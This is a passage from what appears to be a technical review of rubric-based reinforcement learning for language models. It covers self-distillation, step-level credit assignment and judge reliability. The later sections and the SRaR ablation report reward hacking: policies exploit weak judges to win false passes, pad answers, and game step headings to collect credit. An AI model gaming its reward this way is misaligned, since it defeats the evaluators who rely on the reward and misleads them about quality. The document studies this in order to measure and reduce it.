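| Distillation alone | 50.4 | 51.5 | – | – |
| Standard method with distillation | 56.7 | 57.4 | 52.7 | 38.1 |
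| Standard method | 60.3 | 61.4 | 53.9 | 40.2 |

Distillation alone left Qwen3-8B below its untrained scores on all seven benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, from 41.9 to 30.6. The combined version adds the distillation loss to the GRPO loss with a coefficient of 0.01, which made the distillation gradient about a fifth as large as the GRPO gradient. Even so, adding it lowered the score on every benchmark for all three models. In medicine, models trained with the combined version met 29.1 per cent of the criteria that the initial model had failed, compared with 36.7 per cent for the standard method.

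Xia and colleagues also found that distillation alone reduced the average score from 57.4 to 54.4 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B and from 64.2 to 60.1 for Qwen3-4B. The larger model improved slightly on held-out questions from the two training sets but lost 9.9 points on HealthBench. Its average therefore fell mainly because it got worse at other kinds of question, rather than because it failed to learn the rubrics.

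### Why the papers disagree

RGSD and Zhu and colleagues' version share the basic idea but differ in many details:

| | RGSD | Distillation in Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Frozen copy of the initial model | Current policy |
| Loss | Clipped Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
| Qwen3 reasoning | On, but left out of the loss | Off |
| Training questions | RubricHub | RaR-Medicine and RaR-Science |
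| Learning rate | $4.2\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Training | Five passes, best checkpoint reported | 400 steps |

The judge can explain part of the gap between distillation and GRPO, because Zhu and colleagues trained GRPO with gpt-oss-120b, the stronger judge in Rezaei and colleagues' comparison. It can't explain why distillation made a model worse than it was before training. The choice of checkpoint doesn't explain that result either. RGSD's medical scores with the Qwen2.5 models were still rising at the end of training, so reporting the best checkpoint didn't hide a late decline there.

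A moving teacher is a more plausible cause. Suppose the policy gives a word a probability of 0.10, and the rubric always triples the word's odds. A frozen teacher gives the word 0.25, and the student stops there. If the teacher is the current policy, it gives 0.50 once the student reaches 0.25, then 0.75 once the student reaches 0.50. A small preference caused by the prompt's wording can grow this way even if it is unrelated to quality. In practice, the rubric should have less effect as the student absorbs it, so the drift may eventually stop.

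The loss may also matter, because without clipping, a few positions with very different predictions can dominate the update. Another possible cause is the negative criteria in the RaR datasets. CoCA's prompts present these as mistakes to avoid, but Zhu and colleagues don't say how the distillation prompt words them. A teacher that received "gives the full dose without mentioning the risk" as a requirement would train the student to make that mistake. Because so many settings differ at once, the published scores can't separate these explanations.

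### Missing statements

Despite these results, distillation can help with omissions, where redistributing credit has no faulty token to blame.

In the earlier example, a warning could have followed the recommended dose. Suppose the policy gives a paragraph break there a probability of 0.90 and "However" 0.01, and it writes the break. With an advantage of −0.3, a gradient step lowers the logit of the break and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. The logit of "However" rises by 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 times the learning rate. If the teacher gives "However" a probability of 0.40, a gradient step on forward KL raises its logit by 0.40 − 0.01 = 0.39 times the same rate.

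GRPO and CoCA normally train the model to include a missing statement by using other responses in the group that contain it. When every response omits the statement, the criterion is inactive and provides no training signal.

But distillation supplies only the start of the missing warning. The teacher predicts each next word in the student's own text, which continues with the new paragraph rather than "However", so it never predicts the rest of the warning. The student has to begin a warning itself before later updates can improve what follows.

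### CriPO: a hint for criteria that no response met

Xia and colleagues keep GRPO as the main method and use distillation only for criteria that every response in the group failed. CriPO takes the response with the highest advantage, shows the policy the question, the whole response and the unmet criteria, and asks for a revision. This prompt defines the teacher, and the loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)$$

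The set $\mathcal T$ is the smallest set of positions that accounts for 95 per cent of the total divergence. In the first batch of medical questions, it contained about a third of the tokens. Because the teacher is conditioned on the whole response, its predictions can match most of the response and differ where the missing content belongs.

CriPO adds this loss to the GRPO loss with the coefficient $2s\beta$, where $s$ is the share of responses with a non-negative advantage. If three of eight responses qualify, the coefficient is $0.75\beta$. The setting $\beta$ stays fixed for the first three quarters of training and falls to zero over the last quarter. For suppressed criteria, CriPO also uses the advantage correction described earlier.

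CriPO scored 64.1 per cent with Qwen3-1.7B and 72.4 per cent with Qwen3-4B, compared with 61.2 and 69.1 per cent for GRPO. It took about 7 per cent more training time and produced longer answers than GRPO. Adding distillation to GRPO therefore improved results here, although it worsened them in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. CriPO's distillation is much narrower, since it teaches only unmet criteria, at selected positions in the best response. But CriPO also corrects the advantages, and its gain includes the effect of that correction.

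The hint clearly helps while it is in the prompt. When Xia and colleagues sampled four revisions for each test question, the best one met 43 to 64 per cent of the criteria that the student had missed. Much less of this gain remained after training. With Qwen3-4B, adding distillation to GRPO lowered the average number of criteria that every response failed from 3.01 to 2.85 in medicine and from 2.19 to 2.00 in science.

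### RuACT: hints for failures, finer criteria for successes

*RuACT* tested hints on 100 question-criterion pairs where all eight earlier responses had failed the criterion. When Qwen3-4B answered again, it met the criterion in 1.13 per cent of responses with no hint, 3.38 per cent with generic instructions and 91.25 per cent with the criterion in the prompt. The model can therefore meet most of these criteria but rarely does so without seeing them.

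Like CriPO, RuACT distils such criteria with forward KL on the best response in the group, but it first checks that the hint improves the answer as a whole. The policy writes one extra response $\tilde y$ with up to three failed criteria in its prompt, and distillation goes ahead only if

$$R(\tilde y)>\max_i R_i$$

This test ties the imitation to the judge's verdicts, which RGSD doesn't use. A hint fails if it leads the model to add the missing warning but spoil the rest of the answer. Passing the test shows only that the new response is better overall, so the teacher's signal at individual positions in the old response could still be wrong. The new response contains the complete warning, but RuACT uses it only for the test and doesn't train on its text.

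For a criterion that every response meets, a hint is of little use. RuACT has a model write narrower child criteria and keeps up to three on which the responses differ. The parent keeps half of its weight and the $m_j$ children share the other half:

$$R'_{ij}=\frac{s_j}{S}\left[\frac12 z_{ij}+\frac{1}{2m_j}\sum_{k=1}^{m_j}z_{ijk}\right]$$

Here $z_{ijk}$ is the verdict on child $k$. Suppose all eight bicarbonate replies meet the criterion of applying the formula correctly, which is worth 5 of 22 points. If its children require the formula in writing and units at each step, a reply gets 5 points for meeting both, 3.75 for meeting one, and 2.5 for meeting neither. The previously inactive criterion now distinguishes between the replies and is still worth at most 5 points.

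*RuACT* reports these averages over RaR-Medicine, HealthBench, RaR-Science and ResearchQA after 200 training steps:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.2 | 52.8 |
| GRPO | 45.0 | 56.5 |
| Hints only | 46.3 | 57.6 |
| Child criteria only | 47.0 | 57.3 |
| RuACT | 47.2 | 59.1 |

The child criteria provide nearly all the gain for the smaller model. The larger model does better with both parts together, and ResearchQA accounts for almost half of its improvement over GRPO.

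*RuACT* tracked 931 failed criteria and counted each as recovered if any of eight responses without hints met it. The recovery rate was 35.0 per cent with GRPO alone and 42.9 per cent with RuACT. Training with RuACT therefore taught the model more of the behaviour than GRPO alone did, but much less than the 91.25 per cent with the criterion in the prompt might suggest, even though one success in eight was enough.

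With the child criteria, far more rewards differed within a group, but the extra differences were only partly meaningful. Agreement between the rewards and an independent judge's view of quality rose from 57.7 to 60.8 per cent. A shuffled control produced just as many differences, but agreement with the judge fell to 53.6 per cent.

### ORSD: rubrics written from the policy's own attempts

*Using Experience Twice* applies rubric hints to agents, whose reward often comes only at the end of a task. In its method, Online Rubric Self-Distillation (ORSD), the policy writes the rubrics itself. After eight attempts at a task, it reads all eight without their rewards and writes four candidate rubrics for how to carry out the task. A rubric might require the agent to check a product's attributes before buying it.

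A frozen judge scores every attempt on each rubric, and ORSD keeps the rubric whose scores have the highest rank correlation with the rewards. This favours rubrics that describe what separated good attempts from bad ones. But with only eight attempts, the best of four rubrics that had no relation to success would still have an average correlation of about 0.4 by chance, assuming their scores were independent.

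ORSD then computes how much each token's log-probability changes when the chosen rubric is added to the prompt, and adds this change to the GRPO advantage with a coefficient of 0.01. It therefore needs no separate distillation loss.

On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, ORSD's success rate was 12.1 points higher than GRPO's with Qwen3-1.7B and 3.4 points higher with Qwen3-4B. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it beat the next-best method by 2.8 and 10.9 points, respectively.

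These gains are large for such a small correction. A token that becomes three times as likely with the rubric has only 0.011 added to its advantage, while advantages in a group with mixed results are typically around 1. The correction matters most when the advantage is close to zero. The small coefficient limits the damage from misleading shifts like those in He and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

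ORSD changes the advantages only of tokens that the policy wrote, so it doesn't solve the problem of omissions. If an agent buys a product without checking its attributes, the rubric can make the purchase less likely at that point but doesn't specifically make the missing check more likely.

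## Judges that name the step or passage they are judging

A judge has to read a response to mark it, so it could also report where the response met or broke each criterion. Training would then not need RTT's separate discriminator or CoCA's extra passes through the policy. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SRaR, which takes this approach in mathematics, where solutions divide naturally into steps.

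A model first checked every step in about 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with the right final answer, 18.2 per cent of the steps were wrong, while 49.9 per cent of the steps in solutions with the wrong answer were correct. Uniform broadcast tends to reinforce those wrong steps and discourage those correct ones.

### Three kinds of criterion

To write the rubrics, GPT-5 solves each problem several times, then compares its correct solutions with its flawed ones. The 16,560 rubrics contain 7.5 criteria on average. One states the final answer, and the others are of three kinds:

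- **Suggest** criteria describe standard reasoning that a valid solution should contain (4.6 per problem).
- **Pitfall** criteria are negative criteria that describe known errors (1.3 per problem).
- **Bonus** criteria describe optional insights, such as a much shorter derivation (0.7 per problem).

One problem asks for $xy+1/(xy)$, given $x+1/y=3$ and $y+1/x=4$. Multiplying the equations gives $xy+2+1/(xy)=12$, so the answer is 10. The rubric has three suggest criteria, for multiplying the equations, expanding the product and subtracting the 2. The pitfall is omitting the 2 from the expansion, and the bonus is for reaching the answer without solving for $x$ or $y$.

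### From verdicts to step advantages

The policy has to write its solution under numbered step headings. For each criterion, the judge returns a verdict $z_{ij}$ and the number of the step it concerns, or a special code if the criterion concerns the whole solution or no step at all. The program then calculates the advantages:

1. Each kind of criterion has a fixed budget, positive for suggest and bonus criteria and negative for pitfalls. The program divides the budget equally among the criteria of that kind, so that criterion $j$ is worth $v_j$.
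2. The score of step $k$ in response $i$ is the sum of $v_jz_{ij}$ over the criteria that the judge assigned to that step. Call it $d_{ik}$.
3. The program standardises this score against step $k$ in the other responses to the same problem, using the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. It includes only responses in which the judge assigned at least one criterion to step $k$. If there is only one, the result is zero.
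4. Every token in the step receives

$$\hat A_{ik}=A_i^{\text{outcome}}+\frac{d_{ik}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The first term is the ordinary GRPO advantage, based on whether the final answer is right and whether the response follows the required format. The program standardises it separately from the rubric scores, so they don't affect it.

### One correct step and one wrong step

Suppose each suggest criterion in the example is worth 0.3, the pitfall is worth −0.3, and the bonus is left out. Response A multiplies the equations correctly in step 1, but omits the 2 in step 2 and answers 12. Responses B and C get both steps right. Response D tries another method, meets none of the criteria and gets a wrong answer.

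| Response | Score, step 1 | Score, step 2 | Outcome advantage | Total, step 1 | Total, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1 | −0.42 | −2.35 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 0.6 | +1 | +1.58 | +1.96 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2.73 | −1.58 |

For A's first step, the mean score is 0.225 and the standard deviation 0.13, so the rubric adds 0.58 to the outcome advantage of −1. For its second step, the rubric subtracts 1.35. Training therefore discourages both steps, but it discourages the wrong one more than five times as strongly as the correct one.

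Whether a correct step in a failed solution gets a positive advantage depends on the difficulty of the problem. Suppose that a step can have only two scores, that a share $p$ of the responses get it right, and that a share $q$ reach the right answer. The correct step's total advantage is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}-\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

which is positive only if $p+q<1$. By the same calculation, a wrong step in a successful solution gets a negative advantage only if $p+q>1$. SRaR can therefore reinforce good steps from failed attempts at hard problems, or discourage errors in successful attempts at easy ones. For any one step, it can't do both.

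The comparison also assumes that step 2 of one solution corresponds to step 2 of another. If response B began with a step that restated the problem, its multiplication would move to step 2, and the program would compare it with the other responses' expansions. Some solutions that Xie and colleagues print begin this way.

### Results in mathematics

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B for 200 steps with thinking mode off, eight responses per problem and gpt-oss-20b as the judge. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests. DAPO is a modified version of GRPO that, like GRPO here, uses no rubric:

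| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 61.7 |
| DAPO | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| RaR | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SRaR | 72.5 | 75.8 |

For the smaller model, assigning the rubric scores to steps gained 3.6 points over RaR, about twice RaR's gain over DAPO. It also beat RaR when both methods used only suggest criteria (by 2.9 points), only pitfalls (4.3) or only bonuses (2.9).

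Xie and colleagues report that gains were larger on tests with longer solutions, with a correlation of 0.91 across the six tests for the 8B model. The 32B model doesn't fit this pattern. On Minerva, where solutions averaged 1.6 steps, SRaR's lead over RaR was zero for the 8B model and 6.6 points for the 32B model. On AIME 2025, where they averaged 3.6 steps, the lead was 5.8 points for the 8B model and 0.8 for the 32B model.

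SRaR also reduced repetition. RaR's policy often revised its work without reaching a conclusion. On AIME 2025, 48.1 per cent of its 960 responses met at least one of four tests for looping, such as restarting at step 1. With SRaR, 26.5 per cent did. The evidence that the reasoning itself improved is weaker. Fourteen of SRaR's 30 solutions had a correct answer and no wrong step, compared with 10 of 29 for RaR.

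### How much depends on telling steps apart

Without standardisation across responses, the average fell to 56.8 per cent. Criteria that every response met still earned positive credit, and the policy learned to collect all of it by writing its whole solution under a single "Step 1" heading. Standardisation prevents this because such a criterion, when assigned to the same step in every response, adds nothing to the differences between responses.

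Another variant combined the outcome and the rubric into one number and gave it to the tokens of every step the judge had scored. It averaged 72.1 per cent, 0.5 points below the full method. If the variant worked as described, it didn't distinguish right steps from wrong ones within a response, yet it achieved most of SRaR's gain over RaR. Much of the improvement may therefore come from something other than precise credit, perhaps from leaving unscored text out of the update.

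A higher rubric score raises a step's total advantage, even though the outcome and rubric advantages are computed separately before they are added. Xie and colleagues argue that this separation prevents a response from inflating its overall advantage by exploiting the rubric, because rubric scores stay out of the outcome term. In the example, however, response B's second step gets +1.96, nearly twice what it would get for the right answer alone. In a group of eight, the rubric term for a step can reach 2.65.

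### Does the judge name the right step?

Xie and colleagues tested this directly. Two of them annotated 664 criteria in 100 responses from training, giving a verdict and a step for each. The judge agreed with 89.3 per cent of their verdicts. When the judge and the annotators both named a specific step, it was the same step 80.7 per cent of the time.

Getting one in five locations wrong is a substantial error rate when solutions have so few steps. With three steps to choose from, random guesses would agree a third of the time, and the published figure does not correct for chance. It also excludes cases where either side named no step, which may include many omissions. Separate figures for met and failed criteria would show whether the judge can locate something that is missing.

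SRaR's results depend on the judge. Its average was 70.9 per cent with Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1.7 points lower than with gpt-oss-20b. That is still above RaR's 69.0, but RaR was tested only with gpt-oss-20b, so the two scores come from different judges. The experiment also doesn't show whether Qwen3-30B-A3B gave worse verdicts or named worse locations.

### Programs

Xie and colleagues also tried SRaR on 12,000 programming problems, with unit tests in place of the check on the final answer. Averaged over four benchmarks, it scored 1.0 point higher than RaR but only 0.4 higher than DAPO, which used the unit tests alone. RaR scored lower than DAPO, so in this experiment most of SRaR's advantage over RaR came from avoiding the harm done by RaR's response-level rubric score.

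Running a program also offers a more objective way to locate an error. In *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026) run a failed program and a reference solution and record what each does. They find the first point where the two diverge in meaning, assign the advantage only to the tokens responsible, and exclude all later tokens. The method reached 82.1 per cent on HumanEval and 68.9 per cent on MBPP, which is 3.1 and 1.5 points above GRPO.

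This approach needs no judge, but it needs a reference solution and a program that follows roughly the same algorithm. It can't assess criteria such as readability, which don't affect what a program does when it runs.

### DRACO: citing the steps of an agent's task

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, such as paying every pending request from a list of contacts. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trains agents using only a rubric, without checking whether they complete the task. For each task, the judge writes criteria from the instructions and from the policy's own attempts, and the program keeps those that at least one attempt failed. The judge then marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable and cites the steps responsible.

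With $P_i$ passes and $F_i$ failures, the reward is $(P_i-F_i)/(P_i+F_i)$, which GRPO standardises into the advantage $A_i$. The quality $Q_k$ of a step is the share of the criteria citing it that passed. A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. If $A_i$ is positive, the step's weight $w_k$ is $Q_k$. If $A_i$ is negative, the weight is $1-Q_k$, so that the worst steps receive most of the blame. Each token in step $k$ gets

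$$a_{ik}=A_i\,\frac{N\,w_k}{n_k\sum_l w_l}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ the number in all steps.

The figures below come from a real attempt with a positive advantage. The last column is the step's share of the total advantage over all tokens:

| Step | Citing criteria passed | Citing criteria failed | Quality | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
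| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 14% |

The attempt failed three of its five criteria, but its advantage is positive because the others in its group did worse on average. Training still reinforces steps 4 and 6, although most of the criteria citing them failed. As in CoRT, the weights can reduce an advantage to zero but can't reverse its sign. Gandhi and colleagues see this as protection against a mistaken judge, whereas SRaR gives up that protection so that training can discourage part of a successful response.

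There is also little evidence for each step. Half of all steps have at most one citation, so a single verdict usually decides whether the quality is 0 or 1. Steps 1 and 2 in the table get top marks because of one broad criterion that cites six steps.

### Results for agents

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. The tests were two sets of new AppWorld tasks, the harder of which includes unfamiliar apps, and a set of banking conversations from τ-bench, a customer-service test. The table shows success rates in per cent:

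| Training reward | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, hard | τ-bench, banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| Unit tests of task success | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Fixed rubric, step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| New rubric for each task | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| New rubric, step credit (DRACO) | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |

With new rubrics, step credit raised scores on the three tests by 3.2, 2.2 and 0.7 points. With the fixed rubric, it raised the first score by 0.8 points and lowered the other two. Gandhi and colleagues explain that step credit cannot distinguish between steps when a response passes every criterion. In the last quarter of training with the fixed rubric, 92 per cent of attempts did not have a mix of passed and failed criteria, compared with 57 per cent for DRACO.

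The paper describes the update for such attempts as identical to ordinary GRPO, but its formula weights tokens differently when steps vary in length. If two equally good steps have 2 and 4 tokens and $A_i$ is 1, each token in the shorter step gets 1.5 and each token in the longer step gets 0.75. "Step credit" therefore also gives long and short steps equal total influence, and the experiments don't separate this effect from the effect of the judge's citations.

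Random rewards raised the normal AppWorld score to 74.0 per cent, so some of the gain over the untrained model doesn't depend on the content of the reward. Gandhi and colleagues repeated the tests but not the training, which makes the smaller differences uncertain. They acknowledge that better task scores don't show that the credit went to the right steps. They report no direct check of the cited steps, such as the comparison with human annotators that Xie and colleagues made.

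### GenRubric: when the output is the rubric

The tokens being judged are easy to locate when the output format marks them. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to write rubrics, whose format lets a program find the exact tokens of each criterion and its weight.

For each question, the policy writes eight rubrics, and a fixed model writes one response guided by each. The same model, acting as judge, then marks every response against every rubric. A rubric earns a high reward $r_i$ if its response scores well on all the rubrics and if its own scores distinguish between responses. The tokens of criterion $k$ in rubric $i$ receive

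$$r_{ik}=r_i+0.1\,\sigma_{ik}-0.1\,u_{ik}$$

where $\sigma_{ik}$ is the standard deviation of the criterion's verdicts across the responses. The redundancy $u_{ik}$ is the number of other criteria in the rubric with exactly the same verdicts, divided by the total number of criteria. Brackets and other formatting receive $r_i$. The program subtracts the average token reward in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

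Suppose a rubric of ten criteria has a reward of 0.70, equal to the group average. A criterion that half the responses meet, and whose pattern of verdicts is unique, gets a reward of 0.75, an advantage of +0.05. If every response meets five of the other criteria, those five have identical verdicts, and each gets a reward of 0.66, an advantage of −0.04. Training then makes the useful criterion more likely and the five redundant ones less likely. If the whole rubric's reward were 0.2 above average, all its criteria would get positive advantages.

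Two different criteria can have identical verdicts by coincidence, especially with only eight responses. One might require a correct dose and the other a warning, and each response might contain both or neither. The formula would then penalise both criteria as redundant, although a later response might meet only one of them.

Chen and colleagues tested the rubrics by using them to rank eight models' responses to 700 questions, then comparing the rankings with those from experts' rubrics. The average rank correlation was 0.45 for GenRubric-8B, 0.43 for GPT-5.2 and 0.17 for the Qwen3-8B base model. GenRubric-8B's rubrics were about twice as long as GPT-5.2's, and GenRubric-8B had supervised training on about 207,000 examples before reinforcement learning. These figures therefore don't show how much the separate credit for each criterion contributed.

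### What it costs to ask where

SRaR adds little judging because the judge returns step numbers along with its verdict. It mainly requires responses whose numbered steps correspond across the group. Requiring numbered step headings did little harm in mathematics, where DAPO averaged 67.3 per cent with them and 67.9 without. Medical advice is harder to fit into this format because two good answers may cover the same points in a different order.

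DRACO needs a stronger judge and more calls to it. The judge, GPT-5.4, cost $1,607 for 100 training steps with 96 attempts each, or about 17 cents per attempt. This includes writing and merging the rubrics, marking the attempts and assigning credit. When the policy judged its own attempts, the cost fell to $316, but the success rate on the normal AppWorld tasks fell from 85.3 to 81.1 per cent. That is lower than the 82.1 per cent reached with GPT-5.4's rubrics and no step credit.

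For every question, GenRubric's judge scores eight responses against eight rubrics, 64 pairs in all, though it doesn't have to locate a step or passage. Kumar and colleagues use execution traces, which require no judge calls and add 18 per cent to training time.

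## How reliable the judge's verdicts are as a training signal

Credit assignment determines which tokens a verdict affects, but it can't correct a wrong verdict. Wrong verdicts also tend to become more common during training, because the policy learns to write whatever the judge passes.

### Wrong verdicts and incomplete rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate two causes of reward hacking. The judge may pass a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important even though the judge applies it correctly. They isolate the first cause by grading the same responses against the same rubrics twice, once with the training judge and once with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so any difference in reward must come from the verdicts. They isolate the second by having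 the three panel models compare responses with and without the rubric.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions from RubricHub, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (gpt-oss-120b) in each domain. Before training, they compared the candidate judges with the panel's majority verdict on 1,000 questions per domain. The table gives percentages of all verdicts:

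| Judge | False passes: medicine | Science | False fails: medicine | Science | Agreement: medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 82.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 61.9 | 67.5 |

These figures understate how often a pass is wrong, because the untrained model fails most criteria. In medicine, the panel gave that model only about a quarter of the available weight. By a rough calculation, about 37 per cent of the passes awarded by GPT-4o-mini and 18 per cent of those awarded by gpt-oss-120b were therefore wrong before training began.

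### What training does to the errors

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had begun to pass since the previous check. Their exploitation rate is the share of these new passes, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

$$E=\frac{\sum_j s_jN_jJ_j}{\sum_j s_jN_j}$$

The sums run over the criteria of all the test questions. $N_j$ is 1 if the pass is new, and $J_j$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

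With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. Under the weak medical judge, the rate also rose by about 25 points for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a more capable policy doesn't avoid the problem.

The share of new passes that are false can rise even if the judge gets no worse. Suppose random errors produce 54 false new passes in every interval. If the policy learns to meet 80 criteria in the first interval, 40 per cent of the new passes are false. If it learns to meet only 30 in a later interval, the share rises to 64 per cent.

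This isn't the whole explanation. GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising to the end of training, which random errors at a constant rate wouldn't cause. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. The HealthBench score, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. Training with the strong judge instead gave a final HealthBench score of 0.316. On these rubric-based measures, the model trained with the weak judge still ended better than it started, but the later steps lowered both scores.

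Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrong passes into three types of about equal size. In the first, the response meets only part of a compound criterion. For example, a reply to the bicarbonate question might show the steps to 780 mEq but never give the reduced dose. In the second, the judge infers something the response doesn't state, such as a warning from a cautious tone. In the third, the response covers the right topic but doesn't make the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

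*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar failure, "Vacuous Credit", in which a response gets the same reward whether it provides required information or leaves it out. GRPO can then reinforce generic statements instead of the specific content the rubric requires.

### Agreement with human experts

The panel consists of three language models, and each one's verdicts match those of the other two 95 to 97 per cent of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the judges against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each domain. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for passes and fails so that both count equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

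The panel therefore agreed with the experts no more closely than the strong training judge, gpt-oss-120b, did. When all three panel members reject a pass from that judge, we can't be sure which is wrong, so the 15 to 28 per cent exploitation rates under it may include cases where the judge was right.

Agreement among models is generally weak evidence of accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made judges agree more with one another but not with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that how far judges fall short of human agreement depends on the rubric. When rating task quality, judges correlated with people 88 per cent as strongly as people correlated with one another, but the figures were only 58 and 66 per cent on two subjective rubrics.

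Experts also disagree with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the 29,511 response-criterion pairs in HealthBench's validation data, each of which at least two physicians had marked. Of their verdicts, 77 per cent were passes, and two physicians who each gave passes at random at that rate would agree about 65 per cent of the time. A judge that passed everything would match 77 per cent of the verdicts, so researchers prefer measures that give passes and fails equal weight.

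Three other benchmarks allow a comparison between judges and experts. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, checks its English-language judges against the original physicians on 52 conversations. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) uses financial analysts' verdicts on 4,052 items, and *BLUEX v2* (2026) uses 200 verdicts on answers to Brazilian university entrance exams:

| Benchmark | Measure | Between experts | Judge and expert |
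|---|---|---|---|
| JHealthBench-L | Balanced F1 | 0.728 | 0.667–0.674 |
| FinResearchBench II | Agreement | 81.1% | 84.8% |
| BLUEX v2 | Agreement | 94.5% | 87.0–89.5% |

When experts often disagree, a judge can thus agree with them about as well as they agree with one another. On the exam answers, where the experts nearly always agreed, the judge was clearly less reliable, and most of its errors were false passes. The choice of judge matters a great deal on difficult items. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a comparison of 18 rubric judges on the harder half of a set of disputed items. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 55.7 to 84.8 per cent, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

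### When judges without the rubric prefer the untrained model

A better judge doesn't help with an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model with the one trained on medicine under the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. These are their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

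| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, had 90.2 per cent of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content had 8.6 per cent. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer needs but not every false or irrelevant statement it might contain. Training raised the score on the rewarding criteria from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent and lowered the score on the penalising criteria from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a loss of appropriateness that fits the same pattern.

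The longer answers contained more false claims, but not necessarily a larger proportion of false claims. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed individual questions through training, scores on presence criteria correlated with the number of false claims (0.20) but not with the error rate (−0.01). The fall in factual correctness may therefore come mostly from the answers' length.

The judges' instructions also affect this result. When comparing responses without a rubric, judges are told to score a response that lists many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's short answers. On HealthBench prompts, where training made answers only 1.7 times as long, the preference for the untrained model was much weaker, and it won on 57 per cent of the prompts for which both kinds of judging produced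 a winner.

Better verdicts still reduced the drop in the overall rating given without a rubric. In medicine, that rating fell by 2.26 points under the weak training judge and by 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points under the weak judge and by 0.31 under the strong one.

### A diagnostic from the policy's own likelihoods

A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalisation gap. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten responses to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt. The program then computes how likely the same policy would be to write them without the rubric. With $C$ for the rubric, the gap is

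$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,C)}\right]$$

where $T$ is the length of the response. The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it. *CoRT* makes a similar comparison token by token, whereas this measure averages over whole responses.

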